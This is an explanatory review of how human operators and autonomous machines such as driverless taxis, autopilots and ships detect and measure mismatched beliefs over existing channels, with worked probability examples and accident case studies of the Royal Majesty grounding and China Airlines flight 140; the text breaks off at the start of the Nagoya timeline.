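# Shared Situational Awareness Between a Human Operator and an Autonomous Machine: Detecting and Correcting Mismatched Beliefs Over Existing Channels

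## Background: the operator, the machine and the link between them

Shared situational awareness between a person and an autonomous machine is the degree to which the two hold the same beliefs about the things both need to know. The person may be a pilot using an autopilot or a technician remotely helping a fleet of driverless taxis. Person and machine learn about the world through different instruments, so their beliefs diverge. More communication would often correct this, but radio bandwidth and human attention are limited. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics and logic have therefore looked for ways to detect and correct these differences using only the commands, reports, displays and movements that already pass between the two.

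### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals and monitors a machine that senses and acts for itself. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In plain teleoperation, by contrast, the person steers the machine from a distance and the machine makes no decisions. Sheridan, in *Automation*, breaks the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring the automatic operation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. The supervisor programs and intervenes by sending commands to the machine, and monitors and diagnoses using the information it sends back.

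Operators of driverless taxis may supervise them only loosely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote agents do not watch any vehicle continuously. They respond when a vehicle sends a request, and the driving software may use or reject their advice. The vehicle therefore does most of the monitoring, and has to detect when it needs help and request it. An agent who was not watching knows nothing about the street scene until the request arrives, and then has to assess it while the vehicle waits.

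Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the vehicle may send the agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can view live feeds from the exterior cameras, rewind them, and consult a three-dimensional rendering of what the car perceives around it. The agent can then answer, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path. The camera feed shows the street and the rendering shows how the software interprets it, so an agent who compares them may notice, without any further communication, that the software has missed a parked van.

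Other companies work in much the same way. Seven American developers of autonomous vehicles answered questions about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). These staff generally give guidance and leave steering, braking and acceleration to the vehicle, though Tesla's operators can take over and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. However, in January 2026 a Waymo vehicle sent a query about whether a school bus had active signals, a remote agent wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that a federal investigation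 into such incidents, opened on 6 November, covers 2,895 vehicles.

### Situation awareness, belief, intent and state

The standard account of what a supervisor needs to know is human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. Level 1, perception, is noticing the relevant things in one's surroundings. Level 2, comprehension, is understanding what they mean, and level 3, projection, is predicting how they will soon change. At the construction site, an agent who sees the cones has level 1. An agent who understands that the cones close the left lane has level 2, and one who foresees that the cars behind will soon have to merge has level 3. An agent can do well at one level and still fail at the next.

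Endsley's definition concerns one person. For groups, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a National Academies expert committee, distinguishes team awareness from shared awareness. A team has good team awareness if every member knows what their own job requires, even if the jobs have little in common. Shared awareness is the degree to which members' pictures agree on the things that more than one of them needs to know. The committee thought the openings for disagreement between people and AI systems were "significant", because the two gather information through very different sensors and probably interpret it with quite different mental models. Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024) dispute that the pictures always have to agree, arguing in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* that it is sometimes enough for them to complement each other.

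There is decent evidence that situation awareness matters for performance. The National Academies' committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, many of them military, where situation awareness predicted how well people did. That count alone doesn't show how often researchers looked for the link and failed to find it.

Awareness is too broad a notion to calculate with, and three narrower terms do most of the work in the technical literature.

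- A belief is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has observed. Example: after a look at the cones, the remote agent thinks it 90 per cent likely that the left lane is closed.
- An intent is the goal or plan that an agent is currently pursuing. Example: the vehicle is about to pull into a driveway to let a truck by.
- The state is the actual condition of the world, the machine or the operator, and it includes the machine's mode, meaning the operating setting its software is in. Example: the left lane is in fact open, and the vehicle is in a mode in which it waits for an answer.

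Some machines store their "beliefs" as explicit probabilities. For others, an engineer can work out which probabilities would account for their behavior. The term need not imply an inner life. A mismatch is a difference between operator and machine in belief, in intent or in the state that each assumes. The operator and machine can also agree with each other and both be wrong about the state.

### Two capacities that run short

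What the operator and machine can learn from each other is limited by the rate of the link and by the operator's attention. The rate is measured in bits per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Every message uses some of the link's capacity and some of the operator's attention, but its size in bits has little to do with how much attention it needs. A terse fault code takes a few bits but may require a minute with the manual, while a photograph of the same fault takes millions of bits and perhaps a single glance.

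The operator's attention is often the first limit reached. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) presents attention and working memory (the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once) as critical limits on how operators acquire and interpret information. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, point out that pilots of a conventional airliner have to keep up with as many as 400 separate gauges and other instruments. A faster connection from the engine to the gauges would not help them keep up. Adams and Pew also argue that keeping one's awareness up to date uses the same mental resources as flying. Messages therefore have to be designed to suit the person who receives them. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) similarly concludes from a study of an AI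 coach for racing drivers that the coach's communications should fit the learner's cognitive limits.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and a spike in requests created a backlog, with late answers adding to the congestion. The company later told a public hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders, as the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported. Sending a confirmation takes very little data, but a person has to look at the junction first, and there were too few people to do this for every request promptly.

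In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 in October. If the fleet grows as planned, Waymo will have to add agents at the same rate or give each vehicle less of an agent's time. How busy the agents are also depends on how often vehicles need help, which all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

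Delay is a separate problem that extra capacity does not necessarily fix. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Other companies gave the senator's office averages ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels about three and a half metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay matters a great deal to someone steering but much less to someone deciding which lane a row of cones closes. No one has yet established how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

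### What "without extra bandwidth" permits

An existing channel is any command, report, display, movement or silence that already passes between the operator and the machine. Working without extra bandwidth means using these channels without adding any messages, sensors, displays or link capacity.

Both sides can still make better use of the existing channels. The receiving side can infer more from what already arrives. A vehicle that brakes on an apparently clear road provides some evidence about what its software has detected, even if nobody designed the braking as a signal. A report that fails to arrive on time is evidence too. The sending side can put more useful content into the same slot. If a display's only line of text shows the vehicle's speed, an engineer may decide that showing its next planned turn would be more useful.

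Either side can also compute more without sending data over the link. Software at the operator's desk can run a model of the vehicle forward between reports, and the vehicle can keep an estimate of what the operator has seen so far. The two sides can also agree on rules beforehand. Several of the companies in the Markey inquiry design their vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off to the side of the road, when they cannot communicate with a remote operator in time. An operator who knows this rule and loses the connection still has a good idea of what the vehicle is doing, where otherwise they would have to guess.

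Any question that the vehicle does not already send is a new message and falls outside the limit, however short it is. Sending an existing question twice as often also falls outside it, as would adding a second screen, an eye tracker on the operator's desk or a camera at the roadside, even if these were useful. Waymo's response to the power cut is a borderline case. It began to give its whole fleet more context about regional outages so that vehicles could cross dark junctions more decisively. If that context consists of rules loaded before the vehicle leaves the depot, it is agreement in advance. If it includes live news of which districts have lost power, it is a new message and falls outside the limit, though it may well be worthwhile because it uses a little of the link's capacity to save a lot of attention.

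Methods that add no bandwidth still require other resources. Computation takes processor time and electrical power, which a small machine may not have to spare. Training takes operators away from their work, and they have to remember what they learned. A convention that half the operators have forgotten can be worse than none, because the machine will keep following it. The largest requirement is usually an accurate model of the other party. The National Academies committee expects people and AI systems that work as a team to need up-to-date models of the task, their teammates and themselves. People have to understand how reliable the system is in the current situation, and the system may need a model of its human teammates' condition. In 2022 the committee still listed as an open question whether such a model of the operator improves the machine's performance.

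Errors in these models are hard to notice. Suppose an operator thinks that a vehicle brakes only for obstacles, when it also brakes whenever it loses track of its own position. Each time the vehicle loses its position and brakes, the operator will infer an obstacle that isn't there, and an operator who watches the braking more carefully will make this mistake more often. Better inference from a wrong model can therefore leave the operator's beliefs further from the machine's than no inference at all.

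### A vehicle and a bridge

In this example, a vehicle with a remote operator is travelling to a destination, and there is a bridge ahead. Every ten seconds, the operator sends the vehicle one command and the vehicle sends the operator one report. The report contains only the vehicle's position and mode. The mode field has eight codes, of which the vehicle uses five. There is no video or voice link, and neither the command nor the report has a field for a probability or for the condition of a bridge.

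The bridge is either open or blocked. The operator gives "open" a probability of 0.8, and the vehicle gives it 0.1. Figures so far apart do not require a fault on either side. The operator might be relying on a road map from that morning, and the vehicle on a line of stationary traffic that its sensors have just picked up. Two routes lead to the destination, with these travel times:

| Route | If the bridge is open | If the bridge is blocked |
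|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Detour | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The two probabilities, the operator's 0.8 and the vehicle's 0.1, are the parties' beliefs. The bridge's actual condition and the vehicle's mode are part of the state, and each party's intent is the route it is currently pursuing. Neither party can see the other's probability, so each can learn about the other's belief only from commands, reported positions and modes, a message that fails to arrive, or something they agreed on before the vehicle set out.

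## What a mismatch of beliefs is and how it is measured

In the bridge example, the operator and the vehicle disagree about the state of the world, because the operator thinks the bridge is probably open and the vehicle's estimate is that it is probably blocked. They could also disagree about intent, if the operator expects the vehicle to cross the bridge but it already plans to take the detour. This could happen even if both gave "open" the same probability, for example because the vehicle's software penalises long delays more heavily than the operator would.

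Other mismatches concern the machine itself. An operator who thinks the vehicle is waiting for a command, when it is in a mode that lets it choose its own route, has mode confusion. An operator can also be wrong about what the vehicle can do, for example by assuming that it can recognise a closed barrier from 200 metres when it can only do so from 50.

Each party also has second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the other believes, and these can be wrong even when its other beliefs are right. Suppose the vehicle correctly detects the stationary traffic ahead but wrongly assumes that the operator knows about it. Nothing would then prompt its software to draw the operator's attention to the traffic.

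### A definition in logic

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, define a mismatch exactly. A statement β is a discrepancy between agents i and j if i believes β and j believes that β is false. In symbols, this is Bᵢβ ∧ Bⱼ¬β, where Bᵢ means "agent i believes that". The definition doesn't depend on whether β is true, so an observer can establish that two agents have a discrepancy without knowing which of them is right. It also applies to any kind of agent, whether its beliefs are in a brain, a neural network or a list of formulas.

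A discrepancy is subjective if one of the parties believes that it exists: Bᵢ(Bᵢβ ∧ Bⱼ¬β). An agent will only try to correct a discrepancy that it believes exists. In the paper's example, Mary explains a wet floor to her housemates, Bob and Tom. She knows that it rained in the night and that there is a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, while Tom saw the rain but doesn't know about the hole. Mary therefore only has to tell Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole.

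Shvo and colleagues then give Mary false beliefs about Bob. If she forgets that he knows about the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which is more than he needs. If she mixes him up with Tom, she mentions only the hole, and Bob still can't see why the floor would be wet. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she sees no discrepancy, although there is one, and tells him nothing. On a low-capacity link, second-order errors like these either waste capacity or leave the mismatch in place.

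The definition treats belief as all or nothing, which fits awkwardly with probabilities. Suppose believing something means giving it a probability of at least 0.75. Then the operator believes the bridge is open, the vehicle believes it is blocked, and they have a discrepancy. If the threshold is 0.85 instead, the operator believes neither, and the discrepancy disappears although nobody's probabilities have changed. Shvo and colleagues mention that one could extend the definition to degrees of discrepancy. The definition also leaves out ignorance. An operator who has never thought about the bridge does not believe it is open, so they have no discrepancy with a vehicle that believes it is blocked.

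### Mismatches in recorded conversation

Ignorance was the most common problem when Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, looked for mismatches in the conversations of people working in pairs. They distinguish four types:

- In a belief contradiction, one member believes something and the other believes its negation, as in the logical definition. The operator thinks the bridge is open and the vehicle thinks it is blocked.
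- A false belief conflicts with an established ground truth. The operator relies on the morning's map, and the bridge closed at noon.
- An unsupported belief has nothing to confirm or contradict it, either in the ground truth or in the other member's beliefs. The operator supposes that roadworks have caused a delay, and there is no information about roadworks.
- An omission is a belief that one member holds and the other lacks, though the other's role suggests that they should have it. The vehicle has detected stationary traffic, and the operator has no idea that it is there.

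In the bridge example, the vehicle's report has no field for traffic, so the omission is almost inevitable. Finding false beliefs requires an authoritative record of what is true, which is rarely available on the road. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out that without one, a monitor can look only for the other three types.

The data came from twenty pairs of people playing a video game with four levels of eight minutes each. Both players stood on the same virtual tower and talked over an audio link. The Spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the Photographer had powerful binoculars but depended on the Spotter to know what to look for. A language model transcribed the conversations, human annotators checked the transcripts, and a second language model identified 1,447 discrepancies, or more than two per minute of play. Each pair had between 44 and 176. Omissions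 were by far the most common type, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare. Many pairs had fewer contradictions in the last level than in the first, but their omissions stayed fairly constant.

The experiment's design may partly explain the large share of omissions. The game gave each player information or equipment that the other lacked. The detector also used only the conversation, so it could have counted a fact as missing when a player knew it but didn't mention it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz doubt that the results would carry over to tasks where both team members start with the same information.

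They also tried to predict how many discrepancies each pair would have in the fourth level by averaging its counts from the first three. The predicted and actual counts had a correlation of 0.56, but they caution that this may only reflect stable habits. If some pairs always have many discrepancies and others always have few, past counts will predict future ones even if no discrepancy leads to another. To check the detector, they compared two pairs' scores at finding targets. The pair with more discrepancies scored 5 points out of 19 and the other scored 8, but two pairs are too few to settle much. The four types are useful for describing mismatches between an operator and a machine, but all the players were human and could ask each other questions whenever they liked, so the results can't be used to estimate how often each type would occur with a machine.

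### The distance between two beliefs

When beliefs are probabilities, there are standard ways to calculate how far apart they are. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two parties give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. For the bridge it is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how surprised the two parties would be by the truth. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which is zero for an outcome that is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely.

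| Bridge turns out to be | Operator's surprise | Vehicle's surprise | Operator's minus vehicle's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.32 bits | 3.32 bits | −3.00 bits |
| Blocked | 2.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 2.17 bits |

The divergence from vehicle to operator is the average of the last column, weighted by the vehicle's probabilities: 0.1 × (−3.00) + 0.9 × 2.17 ≈ 1.65 bits. If the vehicle's probabilities are right, this is how much more the truth will surprise the operator than the vehicle, on average. It is not the length of the message needed to correct the mismatch. The divergence from operator to vehicle uses the operator's probabilities and is about 1.97 bits, so any quoted figure should include the direction. The measure is very sensitive to false certainty. If the operator were completely sure that the bridge was open, total variation would rise only to 0.9, but the divergence from vehicle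 to operator would be infinite.

Neither number shows whether the mismatch would change the choice of route. If the bridge is open with probability p, crossing it takes an average of 4p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 16p minutes, which beats the ten-minute detour only if p is above 0.625. Two estimates of p on opposite sides of 0.625 therefore lead to different choices even if they are close, while two on the same side lead to the same choice even if they are far apart.

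| Probabilities of "open" | Total variation | Divergence from first to second | Better routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.008 bits | Detour and bridge |
| 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.47 bits | Bridge and bridge |
| 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.65 bits | Detour and bridge |

A more practical measure is the time each party expects to lose by accepting the other's choice. With a belief of 0.1, the vehicle expects the bridge to take 18.4 minutes, so it would lose 8.4 minutes by accepting the operator's choice. With a belief of 0.8, the operator expects the bridge to take 7.2 minutes and would lose 2.8 minutes by agreeing to the detour. If their beliefs were 0.60 and 0.65, each would lose only 24 seconds. Disagreements close to the threshold therefore waste little time as long as one party is willing to give way. They waste much more if neither notices the disagreement and the operator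 sends a mechanic to meet the vehicle on the wrong road.

Mismatches about capability need a different kind of measure, because operators seldom assign explicit probabilities to how a machine works. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) introduces one for people teaching a robot. In the study, 150 participants taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. With each set, they typed what they meant to teach, and a language model matched the text to a list of concepts. The mismatch score is the fraction of the concepts the robot learned in that round that the teacher had not intended, or 1 if the robot learned nothing. A teacher who wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens gets a score of 1, because the robot learns "small".

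This formula does not count anything that the teacher intended but the robot failed to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to convey different shapes and colors, and the robot learns only the colors. Richter and colleagues give this a score of 0.5, but by their formula it should be 0, since the teacher intended everything that the robot learned. To get 0.5, one has to divide by the number of concepts intended.

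Participants who received feedback based on the score earned 81 per cent of the available points, compared with 73 per cent for those told only whether the robot had learned something and 68 per cent for those given no feedback. The difference between the first two groups was just significant in a one-sided test. However, participants in the first group were no more likely to say that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learns. Their average agreement was 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. The feedback seems to have improved people's performance without improving their understanding of the robot, so better performance is weak evidence that a mismatch has gone away.

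### Agreement and accuracy

If the vehicle adopted the operator's probability of 0.8, every measure of distance between their beliefs would fall to zero. If the bridge were blocked, the vehicle would then drive to it and take 20 minutes instead of the 10 the detour would have taken.

Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, discuss how to score this sort of agreement. When two people answer the same question about a situation, both may be right, only one may be right, or both may be wrong, with the same answer or different ones. Jones and Endsley had earlier classed the same wrong answer as shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues count awareness as shared only if it is also accurate. In their example, seven facts matter. One person reports five of them plus two falsehoods, and another reports four of them plus one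 of the same falsehoods. The two agree on four points, of which three are true, so their shared awareness covers three facts. After studying 17 trainees in a military rescue exercise, they concluded that scores that ignore errors can overstate how well people are doing.

For an operator and a vehicle, it is more useful to distinguish agreement from accuracy. The two can in principle compare their beliefs at any time, but they can't check them against the truth until the vehicle reaches the bridge. If their beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if they have separate sources of information. If both rely on the same out-of-date map, they will agree, and comparing their beliefs won't reveal the error.

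### Finding out what a person is aware of

An engineer can often read a machine's beliefs from its logs, but no such record exists of the operator's beliefs. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and found 38 tools for measuring people's situation awareness. It sorts them into probing techniques, self-ratings, observer ratings and physiological measures.

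The tool with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze probe. An experimenter halts a simulation at unpredictable moments, asks participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and compares their answers with those of experts who know the full situation. Researchers can also compare two participants' answers to score how much awareness they share, and Moens and colleagues report evidence that these scores predict a team's performance. SAGAT can also be used on software, as Gonzalez et al. did to assess the situation awareness of computational models.

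Real-time probes question participants without freezing the task. In the most popular, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), participants answer one question at a time as they work, and the experimenter records how quickly and accurately they respond.

Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64 per cent. These percentages assume that the expected differences were real, so a tool that confirmed a false hypothesis would still be counted as successful. Endsley, who first proposed SAGAT, also wrote *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), which compares it with SPAM. More comparisons by people with no stake in either tool would help.

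Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt anyone, but most studies found no significant correlation between the most popular rating scale and the probes. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate themselves generously. An operator who was sure of the wrong answer about the bridge could get an excellent score. Trained observers can do the rating instead, though their ratings appear to be less reliable for situation awareness than for other non-technical skills. Eye tracking would add a sensor to the operator's desk, and it shows where a person looks, which is evidence of perception but not of comprehension or projection.

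Task performance is not a substitute for any of these measures. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Operators sometimes succeed by luck despite a poor grasp of the situation, or fail for reasons unrelated to their awareness.

Probes are therefore the best way to find out what an operator believes, but they use up the attention that a designer is trying to save. The experiment in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness in a flight simulator* used 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each. In five minutes, a real vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about four kilometres. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* warns that interruptions may make SAGAT hard to use in real traffic.

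SPAM lets the vehicle keep moving, but the operator still has to read, think and answer. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 studies found this for SAGAT. Other reviews disagree about which of the two is more intrusive. People can put off answering a SPAM question until they are less busy, which avoids adding to their workload at the busiest moments but means researchers learn least about them.

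A question can also alter the belief it is meant to measure. An operator who is asked whether the bridge is open will probably start to wonder why. Each question is also an extra message, which a link with no spare capacity cannot carry. Questions are still useful in a simulator, where designers can learn which facts operators tend to miss. On the road, the vehicle has to estimate the operator's beliefs from the commands the operator already sends.

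### Whether the two pictures have to match

Human-factors researchers have long disagreed about how similar team members' beliefs need to be. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) argues that pursuing shared awareness can direct attention to the wrong parts of a task. It treats awareness as a property of a whole system of people and devices, in which each member has the information its own job requires. On this view, members' beliefs may be very different as long as they are compatible.

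Stanton and colleagues give an example from firefighting. A handheld gas analyser detects fumes and shows that the level has passed a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter, recognises the danger and decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, realises there is a risk and orders the crew back to their vehicles. The commander makes the right decision without seeing the reading. The pause works as an existing channel because it conveys a warning even though the firefighter sends no message. They add that signals that depend on custom and practice may cause trouble for people who are new to the system.

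Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that criticisms of her model rested on misunderstandings of it. Her definition of shared awareness gives her some support on this point, since it requires the same picture only where members' needs overlap. The National Academies committee applies the definition this way, recommending displays tailored to each role and a consistent picture only of the information that bears on shared goals. The commander and the firefighter don't both need the gas reading, but they both need to know that the building is dangerous, and after the pause in the doorway they both know it. In this case the two accounts lead to much the same advice.

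They still disagree more about whether a device can have awareness at all. Stanton and colleagues say that the gas analyser has some, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. A later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, *State-of-Science*, concedes that this idea is particularly controversial. It recommends choosing the model to suit the problem. Someone studying a flight, for example, might look at one pilot, at the whole crew, or at the crew together with its instruments and air traffic control. Whether or not a machine has awareness, the designer of a link between it and an operator needs to know what information the machine stores and how it acts on that information.

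The bridge example suggests testing whether two parties' beliefs are compatible, meaning that they lead to choices that fit together. Beliefs of 0.70 and 0.95 pass because both favor the bridge, while beliefs of 0.1 and 0.8 fail. But compatibility can be temporary. If traffic clears and the detour takes only 7 minutes, the bridge is the better route only for beliefs above 0.8125. The party at 0.70 then switches to the detour and the party at 0.95 does not, although neither has learned anything new about the bridge. Two parties who both held 0.70 would have switched together. Compatible beliefs take less communication to maintain than matching ones, but someone has to recheck them whenever circumstances change. This is a good reason to share any fact that later decisions are likely to depend on.

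Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, argue that team members may know different things and even disagree, but must understand their differences well enough to coordinate. Their position is close to the distributed account, with this understanding as an added condition. They draw on earlier research, two studies of teams at work and their own experience with AI agents, and present the cases as illustrations of their framework, not confirmation of it. The condition concerns second-order beliefs, and the operator and vehicle at the bridge do not meet it because neither can see the other's probability. An operator who knew that the vehicle's estimate was 0.1 could keep an estimate of 0.8 for the moment and still realise that the vehicle had probably detected something missing from the morning's map.

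## How mismatched beliefs lead to failures

A mismatch does no harm until someone acts on it. For example, an operator may wrongly believe that a blocked bridge is open, but this matters only if a vehicle heads that way, and even then the vehicle can turn back if somebody notices in time. Accident reports are useful for studying these failures because investigators can compare recordings of what the machine was doing with evidence of what its operators thought it was doing. However, the reports cover only accidents, so they can't be used to estimate how often a mismatch passes without harm.

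### The Royal Majesty: an error that everyone shared

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

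An autopilot steered the Royal Majesty along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do whenever it lost the satellites. It calculated the ship's position from the last known position, heading and speed, without allowing for wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. They pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot for about 33 hours, while the bridge displays showed it on course.

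The officers thought that the receiver was still using satellites, which is a form of mode confusion. The receiver had in fact signalled the change in four ways:

- It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all.
- It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the officers' main console.
- It closed an electronic switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected an alarm to it.
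- It changed the status bits in its data output from "valid" to "invalid".

The receiver's existing output therefore included a warning that the autopilot's software could have used. In a letter about the accident, the NTSB (1997) described the autopilot as "not programmed to detect the mode change and invalid status bits".

The omission came from different assumptions at Raytheon, which built the receiver, and STN Atlas, which built the autopilot. The industry's data standard had no mode code for a satellite receiver that was using dead reckoning, so Raytheon's receiver kept labelling its data as GPS and used the status bits to show that something was wrong. STN Atlas's designers did not expect a device labelled as GPS to send anything but GPS data. They assumed that a receiver without satellites would send blank fields, stop transmitting or keep repeating the same position, and they chose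 not to have the autopilot check the status bits.

STN Atlas had some excuse, because it interpreted the standard as requiring a GPS receiver to leave fields blank when it had no position to give. It also said that the autopilot read an older type of message, and that the type now recommended for GPS data entered the standard only after the company had designed the equipment. The NTSB still concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to recognise the status bits, because the company knew of the standard that contained them and claimed to be compatible with it. The fix would have required new autopilot software but no additional data from the GPS receiver.

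As a check, the autopilot continuously calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. At half a knot, a ship drifts that far in about 13 minutes. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log. The two positions were therefore nearly identical, and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

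The officers had good reason to trust that silence. When the receiver had lost its signal in the past, the alarm had usually sounded and the map on the radar display had jumped about. On this voyage the map was steady. The letters on the receiver's screen were supposed to be the main indication of trouble and the alarm a backup, but the officers had come to rely on the alarm alone. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", a term it borrows from Wiener and Curry.

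### Counting the same evidence more than once

The ship's master required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so their chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. He also asked whether they had seen the buoys that marked the traffic lane to Boston. The chief officer had picked up a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the first buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the first buoy, without mentioning this.

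The second officer, who took the next watch, told the master that he had seen the second buoy, but he never had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master said he did not check the position himself that night because his officers had reported both buoys and the map showed the ship on its intended track. Both reasons depended on the same faulty position, though he treated them as separate pieces of evidence. The map used that position to place the ship, the second officer based his report entirely on it, and the chief officer had used it to decide what his radar target was.

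In the bridge example, suppose an operator starts with even odds that the bridge is open, then looks at a map that is four times as likely to show it as open if it is open than if it is closed. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The operator then checks a second screen, which also shows the bridge as open, and asks a colleague, who says the same. If both relied on the same map, the probability should stay at 0.8. An operator who treats them as independent will multiply the odds by four again for each one, reaching 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985.

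Both operators would choose the bridge, so counting the map three times makes no difference until contrary evidence arrives. Suppose the vehicle slows down in a way that is ten times as likely if the bridge is blocked as if it is open. The operator who counted the map once now has odds of 0.4 to 1 that the bridge is open, a probability of about 0.29, and switches to the detour. The operator who counted it three times still has odds of 6.4 to 1, or about 0.86. The bridge is the better route above 0.625, so this operator stays with it.

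Something similar may explain the second officer's behavior on the Royal Majesty. About two hours before the grounding, a lookout reported a yellow light. Soon after, both lookouts reported several high red lights, which belonged to radio towers on Nantucket and are not generally visible from the traffic lane. Later a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. The NTSB thought the map display had biased his judgment and the chief officer's, and concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

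A second receiver on board could also have revealed the error. It used Loran-C, a system of land-based radio stations, and showed the correct position at the grounding site. The autopilot accepted only one receiver at a time and could not compare the two, so the crew had to do it. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers, since officers who did so regularly should not have missed the discrepancy.

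An automatic log on the back wall of the bridge was recording courses of 197 and 0 degrees while the ship was steering about 336. The log took its course from the GPS receiver, so the mismatch was another sign of the fault. The depth alarm was still set to zero because no one had reset it after leaving port. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, and the NTSB estimated that this setting could have alerted the second officer perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding.

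These clues are easy to spot once you know where the ship ended up. Most of them required an officer to look in the right place and realise that a small oddity mattered. The status bits are better evidence that the existing channels were sufficient, because software could have checked every message without the crew's attention.

### Nagoya: pilot and autopilot in opposition

The crew and autopilot of China Airlines flight 140 were trying to do opposite things, whereas those on the Royal Majesty agreed about where the ship was and where it should go. The Airbus A300 was landing at Nagoya, Japan, on the night of 26 April 1994, with 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered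 a lever that put the aircraft into go-around mode, in which it abandons a landing and climbs away. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds later, killing 264 people.

| Seconds after the lever | What happened |
|---|---|
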